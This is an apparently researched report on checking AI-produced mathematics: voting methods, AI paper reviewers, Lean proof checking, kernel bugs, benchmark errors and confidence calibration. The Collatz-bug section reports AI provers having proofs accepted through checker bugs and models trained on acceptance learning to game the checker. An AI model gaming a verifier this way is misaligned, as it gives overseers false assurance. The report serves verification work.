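Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers match each other. The study used two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without written reasoning. Each size has the same weights, the numbers learned in training, in both modes, so training cannot explain differences between the modes. The two sizes in both modes, plus four other models, made eight configurations. Each configuration answered 1,171 mathematics and science questions eight times, giving 74,944 answers in all.

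Two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, covering two model sizes and five sets of questions. For the larger Qwen3 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. This could be because a reasoning model gets only the hardest questions wrong, and those might have more tempting wrong answers. To test this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The chance of a match still rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions.

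Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the model's answers were right, from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, the two effects roughly cancelled, and voting closed about a quarter of the gap between single-answer accuracy and 100% for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Agreement still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time when the smaller Qwen3 used reasoning, compared with 95% when it didn't. Most of the trouble comes from questions where the samples share a mistake, which agreement cannot reveal. Althoubi cites an audit by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where over 80% of its answers agreed, though the audit did not record the exact model versions.

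Giving more weight to answers that seem more confident didn't help. Althoubi tried seven such methods on all eight configurations and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose different answers only 1.5% of the time, and the weighted vote was right in 56% of those cases.

### Voting on every step

Whole-answer voting can also fail in long derivations because every attempt may be wrong. With a 1% error rate per step and no self-correction, 100 attempts at a 1,000-step derivation would almost certainly all be wrong. Step-level voting settles each small step before starting the next, which stops an error from spoiling everything after it.

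*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model made one move, the smallest possible step. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no reasoning mode, replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each prompt until one reply was three votes ahead of every other, then used the winning position in the next prompt. It made every move correctly.

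If each reply is right with probability p, and the wrong replies are all identical (the worst case for a vote), the chance that a lead of k votes picks the right reply is

P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If 99.9% of replies are right, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate from one in 1,000 to about one in a billion, and the model solves the whole puzzle 99.9% of the time. Without voting, its chance of solving the puzzle would be practically zero. Less reliable models need a larger lead. For a 95% chance of solving the puzzle, the lead must be four votes if 1% of replies are wrong and eight if 10% are. If one particular wrong reply is more likely than the right one, more voting makes the result worse.

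The necessary lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost of n steps is proportional to n × ln n. If 1% of replies are wrong, making the task ten times longer adds about half a vote to the lead. Asking for many moves in one call costs far more, because two long replies rarely match completely. At the same error rate, the cost formula implies that 1,000 moves per call would cost over 10,000 times as much as one move per call.

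The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely. Meyerson and colleagues found that replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The system therefore discarded long or badly formatted replies instead of trying to extract an answer from them. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. When the researchers included the long and badly formatted replies, both votes were wrong on many more steps. Discarding those replies removed some of the shared errors, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

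Two features of the Tower of Hanoi make it possible to vote on each move. The current position contains everything the next move depends on, so the model can ignore the history. Once the strategy is fixed, each position also has only one right reply, so a simple program can count matching votes. A research proof usually has neither feature. A step on page 80 may depend on a definition on page 3, and two mathematicians may continue a proof with different valid lemmas, which would split the vote even though neither made a mistake.

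Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the strategy, so they tested whether it could carry out a strategy but not whether it could find one. They report promising early results with a version in which models also vote on how to break up a multiplication of large numbers. For proofs, it is more practical to vote on a verdict, such as whether a step follows from earlier ones. The value of that vote depends on how well models can find errors.

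### How many errors AI checkers find

In May 2025, AI models could find very few of the errors in research papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers from ten fields with 91 errors that their authors had admitted. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. It was much better at equations and proofs, where it found 63% of the errors in at least one of four attempts.

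Son and colleagues counted every flag that didn't match one of the 91 errors as a false alarm. They thought models were unlikely to be finding other real errors, but any such finds would raise the precision. For this reason, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which tests checkers on mathematics papers that their authors later corrected, treats its precision figures as lower bounds.

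*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, November 2025) tested five models on 713 altered versions of machine-learning papers. Each version contained an error, inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, that invalidated a main claim. GPT-5 did best, locating 19% of the errors when it could name three suspect passages and 39% when it could name ten.

Results were much better by June 2026. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors. It found 55% of them in one reading. A tool that used the same model found 90% by dividing each paper into parts and putting more effort into the difficult ones. Comparing these results with o3's 21% exaggerates the progress, because the 21% covered all kinds of errors and Son and colleagues used a stricter grader.

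Jayaram and colleagues do not give the tool's precision on those papers, but they surveyed authors who had used earlier versions before submitting to two computer science conferences, STOC (theory) and ICML (machine learning). Only 56% of STOC respondents and 65% of ICML respondents said the tool's comments were mostly or entirely factual, but 12% and 35%, respectively, said it had found a significant error in their theory, meaning one that took over an hour to fix.

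*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) describes the newest comparison. The researchers inserted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, then tested 12 systems. The highest recall was 71% in astrophysics, for the researchers' own system, Skepthical, and 81% in machine learning, for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. For mathematical errors, GPT-5.5 had the highest recall in both fields, with 76% in astrophysics and 91% in machine learning.

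When Zubeldia and colleagues asked the coding agent Claude Code in one sentence for a referee report, it found 29% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions and the same model and tools, it found 61%, partly because it now wrote programs to test the calculations. It never downloaded the cited papers, though it could have, and it found 27% of the astrophysics citation errors. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 47%. A report that an AI has checked a paper therefore means little without a description of what the AI did.

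False alarms remain common in mathematics. For most systems, under 10% of all flags on the original papers were judged false, but for the leading models' mathematical flags, the share was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged those mathematical flags, so its mistakes could have made these two figures too high or too low.

At these recall rates, a clean pass is some evidence that a paper's proofs are sound. If a paper starts with an 80% chance of having no serious flaw in its proofs, a clean pass from a checker that finds 76% of such flaws raises that chance to 94%, and a clean pass from one that finds 91% raises it to 98%. *AdvancedMathBench* supports a lower estimate. Its best verifier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected only 56% of invalid proofs for reasons that agreed with the experts', and a clean pass at that rate would raise the chance to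 90%.

Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *K2-Horizon* warns that they can be unnatural, and takes most of its 717 errors in 200 mathematics preprints from the authors' own later corrections. Almost a third of them are overclaims, which go beyond what the paper establishes. Swapping a sign or an operator does not reproduce such mistakes. The papers that Zubeldia and colleagues used were also at most 20 pages long, so their results don't show how often the same systems would find one bad lemma in 200 pages.

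### Why the same checker should not check twice

The SPOT results show roughly how much a checker's misses overlap across attempts. In a single attempt, o3 found 18.4% of the errors. If every error had the same chance of being found in each attempt, o3 would have found 56% of them in four attempts, but it found only 38%. Some errors must have been much harder for o3 than others, and repetition helps least with those.

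Repetition also adds false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that, in each reading, raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of catching a critical error. After ten readings, somebody has to sort through about 100 issues to find, on average, one critical error.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, found the same limit when a model voted repeatedly on whether whole proofs were valid. More votes helped at first, then made almost no difference. In their alternative, OSVerify, one part goes through the proof at several levels of detail and proposes possible errors, and another decides whether each one is real and serious. Nie and colleagues reasoned that judging a specific proposed error is easier than finding an error in a long text.

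They compared the methods on AI solutions to research problems, using a deliberately weak model and allowing each method to reject 5% of the valid solutions. Voting rejected 36% of the invalid ones and OSVerify rejected 58%. If one solution in ten is valid, an expert without a filter reads ten solutions for every valid one. Voting reduces that to about seven, and OSVerify to about five.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an error that several models missed in repeated checks. Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors. OSVerify then found one that affected three places, although it was running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

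If each of the 12 rounds had had an independent 60% chance of catching the error, the chance of all 12 missing it would have been about 1 in 60,000. Someone who was 70% confident in the draft beforehand and treated the rounds as independent would have ended up over 99.99% confident in it, even though it contained a mistake. Liu helped develop OSVerify and chose this example, so it can't be used to estimate how often every round misses an error. Still, it shows that using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their misses will be independent.

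OSVerify also found a mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision.

Checking every step separately seems to help for the same reason as OSVerify's division of labour. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a step-by-step checker found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs, while three methods that judged whole proofs each repeatedly accepted at least one of them. With only ten proofs, the checker's true recall could plausibly be as low as 70%. The checker also did not pass three of the 11 valid proofs, because they relied on conventions that the text did not state. One divided by numbers that the stated conditions allowed to be zero, though experts would assume they weren't.

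Checkers that all accept the same false lemma will miss the error, however they are arranged. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, warns that such an error would pass unnoticed through its own system of attacks and defences. After one check finds no errors, a reader therefore gains most from a check that works differently. For instance, a search for counterexamples, like MathArena's, can show that a theorem is false without relying on any lemma in its proof.

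## What a proof assistant guarantees and what it leaves open

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step fails. If the program works correctly, it catches every invalid step, however long the proof is, whereas a referee or an AI reviewer can overlook a mistake.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every expression has a type. The type of 3, for example, is "natural number". The Lean Language Reference's *The Type System* compares types to sets and expressions to their members. Mathematical statements are also types, and the members of a statement are its proofs. Proving a statement therefore means constructing an expression, called a proof term, whose type is that statement.

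Suppose someone wants to prove "if p and q, then q and p". A proof of "p and q" is a pair, with a proof of p on the left and a proof of q on the right. The proof term is a function that takes such a pair, h, and swaps its halves:

fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩

The kernel works out the type of this term. The right half of h proves q and the left half proves p, so the new pair proves "q and p", which matches the statement. If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, the pair would have proved "p and q", and the kernel would have rejected it. A long proof contains a huge number of such comparisons, but each one follows a fixed rule.

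People rarely write proof terms by hand. They use commands called tactics, which might simplify an equation or split a problem into cases, and the tactics build the term. If a faulty tactic builds a wrong term, the kernel rejects it, so The Lean Language Reference does not count bugs in tactics as a threat to soundness. *What is the kernel?* traces this design to the de Bruijn criterion, under which a reader can ignore errors in the search for a proof and rely only on the small program that checks the result. Once the kernel has accepted a proof term, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician wrote it carefully or an AI model found it by repeated guessing.

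Every proof rests on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and Lean can list the ones a theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof treat equivalent objects as a single object, and one lets a proof pick a member from any collection that isn't empty. If an author marks a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", it appears in the list as an additional axiom.

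An author can also add an axiom openly, as Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* does for known results that nobody has formalised. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, accepts that this may be reasonable for an important result that is too hard to verify, but warns that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". A false axiom can be used to prove anything.

Lean's underlying logic could in principle be inconsistent. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites Benjamin Werner's 1997 translation of a version of this kind of logic into ordinary set theory with added assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore produce one in the set theory too, which would affect much more than Lean.

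### Why length hardly matters

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation depends on 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems). If people had checked them, and each declaration had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 77%.

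With a proof assistant, the sum bound has only three terms instead of 1.5 million. The conclusion can be wrong only if the kernel has a bug that the proof triggers, if the axioms are faulty, or if the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. If the chances of these are 0.01%, 0.01% and 1%, the total is 1.02%. A proof ten times as long has more chances to trigger a kernel bug by accident, but even if that risk grew tenfold, the total would rise only to 1.11%.

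The largest of these risks depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof. The table compares three theorems, using figures that Kevin Buzzard gave on Xena for the second and third statements.

| Theorem | Lean code for the proof | What someone has to read to check the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | A short definition in Mathlib |
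| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib |
| Hodge conjecture | None, as it is still open | Over 10,000 lines outside Mathlib |

The classification's definitions cover most of the 26 exceptional groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But the proof would not reveal an extra entry that wasn't a simple group, because "every finite simple group is on this list" would still be true and Lean would accept its proof.

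### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes a claimed proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's AI model Claude. He released it only as Lean code, in 175,187 files with virtually no comments. He chose not to publish a prose version, which had passed 250,000 pages.

Maier notes that every year people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that they are almost always wrong. That record was a good reason to run several kernels rather than accept the first successful run as final.

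Eight days before the release, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four within a day.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was the easiest part to trust, because other people had written it before there was any proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding it to Mathlib. The statement is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Maier also reports that volunteers combined the proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. That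 would have been very hard if the formal statement had accidentally been too weak.

Alpöge's release also includes the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... Some of these statements were new, so they needed more careful reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that two of them would be false if "less than" were changed to "less than or equal to", because some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros on the boundary that "less than" excludes.

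Compiling the code means running Lean on the source files to build and check the proof terms. This can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled the code for the Riemann hypothesis and obtained the same exported proof.

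A file can compile without proving what it appears to prove, for instance if it quietly redefines a term. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement of Alpöge's theorem and used only Mathlib. Two programs, one of them Comparator, confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's file matched it. Comparator also checks that a proof uses only permitted axioms, and its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, gives the three standard ones as an example. Rubinstein found that Alpöge's theorems depend on no axioms beyond these three.

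Several kernels written in different programming languages then checked the exported proof. The export contains no runnable code, so nothing malicious in the original files could interfere with the checks. Some of the slower runs had not finished by 22 November, but no kernel had rejected the proof.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that they rewrote the code thoroughly because deleting unused code would have removed at most 8% of the original. The new version compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful one. Rubinstein ran six kernels on the short version, and all accepted it.

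Making the proof 230 times shorter gave almost no extra reason to believe the theorem, which was already close to certain. If only people had checked the proof, shortening it that much would have been a very good reason to trust it more. The shorter version mainly helps people who want to study the proof.

The Lean code establishes that the theorem is true without showing most mathematicians why. When Maier wrote, nobody could explain the whole argument, including Alpöge, who said he had not yet mastered large parts of it. Rubinstein, a number theorist, used AI models to write a 265-page guide. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler hypotheses stated in classical terms, but doesn't prove any of them outright.

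Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof, posted on the same day, had the opposite problem. People could read it, but nobody could certify it. Torres reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Readers found problems using AI models, but each one needed a specialist to decide whether it was fatal, repairable or a misunderstanding. Even if the draft is beyond repair, its conclusion is true in the cases that Alpöge's proof covers.

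### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Lean lets users define new types of object, and some definitions refer to themselves inside other types. The kernel rewrites these definitions in a simpler form before checking them. In certain cases, the rewriting dropped part of the definition, so the kernel never checked that part. The disproof put an invalid expression in the unchecked part.

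Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true. Anything follows from False, so the same trick could also have proved the Collatz conjecture. This showed that the fault was in Lean. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, and his colleagues had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel, but only in a week-old version. That version checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed, so an up-to-date version would have exposed the disproof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for this part was adapted from that kernel. As with AI reviewers, a second kernel adds much less protection if it shares the mistakes of the first.

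An ordinary proof was very unlikely to trigger the bug, because triggering it required bypassing Lean's usual checks and sending a definition directly to the kernel. The greater danger is an author or AI model that searches for a way to get a false proof accepted. Such a proof can be short. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, which made Lean display a tiny bogus proof of the theorem as checked.

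It isn't clear how often AI models look for such bugs on their own. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. But an earlier bug let at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appear successful without passing the normal kernel check. This can happen without the model intending to cheat, because a model rewarded in training for proofs that the software accepts will tend to learn whatever gets them accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones and recommends checking them with Comparator.

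Since the Collatz episode, Lean's developers have begun to use kernels that come with their own proofs of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Its proof shows that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. A compiler bug would then have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed. Both versions were among the kernels that accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof.

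### When the formal statement is wrong

Checking a valid proof with more kernels cannot reveal that it proves the wrong statement. Benchmarks for AI provers contain many such statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 4,833 findings from automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total.

Most of these findings are warnings, not confirmed errors. The largest group, with 1,518 findings, concerns possible division by zero. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. A translator who overlooks the subtraction rule might state that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers, which fails in Lean when a is 2 and b is 3.

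Only 398 of the findings came with a machine-checkable proof of the defect. Half of these, 199, were in one benchmark, ProverBench, which declared statements as axioms, so a model could "prove" one just by citing it. Another 79 were statements with counterexamples. Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution against reading any of these totals as an error rate, because several of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of the same benchmark.

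Some of the statements were vacuous, meaning that their conditions could never all hold. For example, "Every natural number below zero is prime" is vacuously true because no natural number is below zero. In a CombiBench problem about periodic sequences, one condition was the negation of something that is always true, so nothing could satisfy it and the theorem had a trivial proof.

Other errors were in the original problem, so even a faithful translation into Lean would have preserved them. ProverBench, for example, gives x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ as the general solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2 and y = 5, but then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The formula has x and u the wrong way round. Swapping them gives x = 1 and y = 4, which satisfies the equation.

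False statements lower the scores of AI provers, because nobody can prove them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective problems and tested two models on both the original and corrected versions. Neither model solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Statements that are too easy raise scores, and they are harder to notice because they produce valid proofs. For example, the AI system Aristotle solved a version of an open problem by Paul Erdős that turned out to be weaker than the one he intended.

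OpenAI's October release shows why people should read the formal statement even when a paper comes with working Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main Lean theorem is only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem.

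### What a Lean proof says about the written proof

Even a correct formal statement may not settle whether the accompanying paper is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes translating a theorem and finding any Lean proof of it from faithfully translating the paper's own argument. If the goal is only to get Lean to accept a proof, an AI model can keep revising its translation until Lean does. When the written argument is wrong, the model has to replace it with another one to get a proof accepted.

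In the simplest example from Bastounis and colleagues, the theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and treats both factors as non-negative. Both steps are wrong, since at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof of the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

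They found less obvious differences in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The theorem says that a fluid driven by a suitable external force can develop a singularity, or "blow up", in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean result needs m + 5.

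Both versions add up an infinite series of waves, whose terms must shrink fast enough for the total to be finite. The paper only needs terms that shrink like 1/k³, where k measures the wave's frequency, while the Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/k⁴, which requires one more derivative. The Lean version is therefore weaker and doesn't confirm the paper's sharper bound. In another part of the proof, both the bound and the method differ.

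Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They conclude that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it doesn't mean that a particular paper is hard to check. When they asked ChatGPT to look for differences in that lemma, it found the extra derivative in about three minutes.

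The suggestion that a Lean proof may offer no confidence in the written argument goes a little too far. Suppose the written proof has a 70% chance of being sound, and the theorem has a 50% chance of being true if the proof is flawed. The theorem then has an 85% chance of being true. If a Lean proof establishes the theorem by a completely different route, the chance that the written proof is sound rises to 70/85, or about 82%, because the Lean proof has ruled out the cases where the theorem is false. The remaining 18% is the chance that the written proof is flawed even though the theorem is true.

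Readers who need only the blow-up theorem can rely on Lean, provided that the formal statement is right. Someone who wants to reuse the lemma should either check the four-derivative bound by hand or use the five-derivative version that Lean has verified.

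## Whether reasoning models lower their confidence in long derivations

Most derivations from AI models come without a Lean proof, and many get no other check. A reader who wants a quick estimate of a derivation's reliability can ask the model how sure it is. For long derivations, the reply helps only if the model's confidence falls as the chance of an error grows.

### What a good discount looks like

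Suppose each step in a derivation has a 99% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right, and any error makes the answer wrong. By the product rule, a model's accuracy will be about 90% on derivations of 10 steps, 61% at 50 steps and 13% at 200, and its confidence should be close to those figures. A model that always states 95% confidence is 5 points overconfident at 10 steps and 82 points overconfident at 200.

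If a model checks its work, its confidence should fall more slowly as a derivation gets longer. Rechecking every step and repairing four errors out of five would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the right confidence would be 98% at 10 steps, 90% at 50 and 67% at 200. A model that doesn't check its work should be much less than 67% confident in a 200-step derivation.

Tests of the same task at several lengths have shown that models don't have a constant error rate, so the product rule gives only a rough target for a model's confidence. The model's measured accuracy on derivations that need the same number of steps is a better target. The length of the reasoning trace is a poorer guide, because a model that spends the second half of its trace checking its work should usually be more confident at the end than it was halfway through.

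### How researchers measure confidence

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence, or they can look at the probability it assigns to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, for example, they can add "So, the answer is" after the model's reasoning and read off the probability of "B". Many companies don't provide access to these probabilities. The method is also weak because if the reasoning has just concluded that B must be right, "B" is almost certain to come next, however bad the reasoning was.

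Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, while AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A model can have a good AUROC even if it barely lowers its confidence for longer derivations. For example, with equal numbers of 10-, 50- and 200-step derivations and the accuracies above, a model that states confidences of 90%, 61% and 13% has an AUROC of 0.85 and an ECE of about zero. If it instead states 99%, 98% and 97%, its AUROC is still 0.85 because the answers are ranked in the same order, but its ECE is 43 points.

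The Brier score combines the two. It averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A stated confidence of 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

Many models give confidence ratings only near the top of the scale. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes asking a model to rate, from 0 to 99, its confidence in the solution it was writing. The model typically gave 98 or 99, so the researchers reported only how often it chose the maximum. A model that never goes below 98 cannot usefully lower its confidence for longer derivations, although its scores might still rank answers usefully.

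### More reasoning on the same questions

If a larger reasoning budget makes a model more accurate on the same questions, its confidence should rise too. The rise is a problem only if confidence increases more than accuracy does.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, how confident they were in their answers at low, medium and high reasoning budgets. The researchers concluded that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. On average, however, a larger budget improved both accuracy and calibration.

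The results depended on the kind of question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, raising the reasoning budget from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. If those are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence rose by about five points, half as much as their accuracy. On SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose much more. The extra reasoning apparently made the models surer of their guesses, even though it can't supply a fact that a model never learned.

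Mei and colleagues also looked at questions the models got wrong at every budget. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the average confidence, which rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took this as a sign that deeper reasoning reinforces mistakes.

That may be true, but a perfectly calibrated model could show the same pattern. Suppose such a model gets 60% of questions right with a small budget and states 60% confidence every time, then gets 80% right with a large budget and states 80%. Its confidence rises by 20 points on the questions it gets wrong both times. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of harm because it includes the questions that the models got right.

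The study also measured how closely models' confidence follows difficulty. If a model states 95% confidence on every question, it gains a point of ECE for every point of accuracy it loses, so the correlation between its ECE and its accuracy is −1. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had a correlation of −1 across the sets of questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with −0.69. A model whose confidence responds so little to difficulty is unlikely to lower its confidence by the right amount for a long derivation.

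*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a larger rise in overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash was given 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which label findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence, and had to guess the missing label. Its labels were on average 6% too confident with no reasoning and 21.3% too confident with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a similar test about causes of cancer, the figure rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

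In Lacombe and colleagues' experiment, "confidence" means how sure the model thinks climate scientists are, not how sure it is of its own answer. A model could overrate the scientists' confidence while being appropriately unsure of its guess. The task also has little to do with derivation, since the right label depends on what a panel of experts decided. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to search the internet, its accuracy rose from 45% to 88%.

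More reasoning didn't steadily reduce accuracy either. On the IPCC statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576 tokens. With only 300 statements, the initial rise could easily be due to chance.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that more reasoning makes models overconfident. They gave the small model Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions on subjects such as counting and logic. They varied how much it reasoned by instructing it to do anything from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking its work. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most.

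The paper's figures for average confidence contradict its title. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 49 points with no reasoning and by 24.5 points with the most reasoning. Accuracy rose by 28 points, so average confidence must have risen too, from about 95% to 98%. Reasoning halved the overconfidence mainly because confidence was already near the maximum and could rise little further.

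The paper's case for drift rests on its ECE values, which can't be right. It reports an ECE of 1.5 points, but overall confidence and overall accuracy differ by 24.5 points, and ECE can't be smaller than that difference. This is because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in the overall averages but not in the ECE. Only 42% of the replies were usable, and Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that this may have favoured confident ones.

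On the questions that require some derivation, the models' confidence rose by less than their accuracy, which is encouraging for mathematics. The clearest increases in overconfidence came from tests of knowledge. However, the derivation problems were short, and the models were still overconfident at every budget.

### Traces that run long on their own

When a model decides how much to write, longer traces tend to go with lower confidence. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found this on GPQA and another set of difficult questions, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy was also lower on longer traces. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that wrong answers often come with longer traces than right ones.

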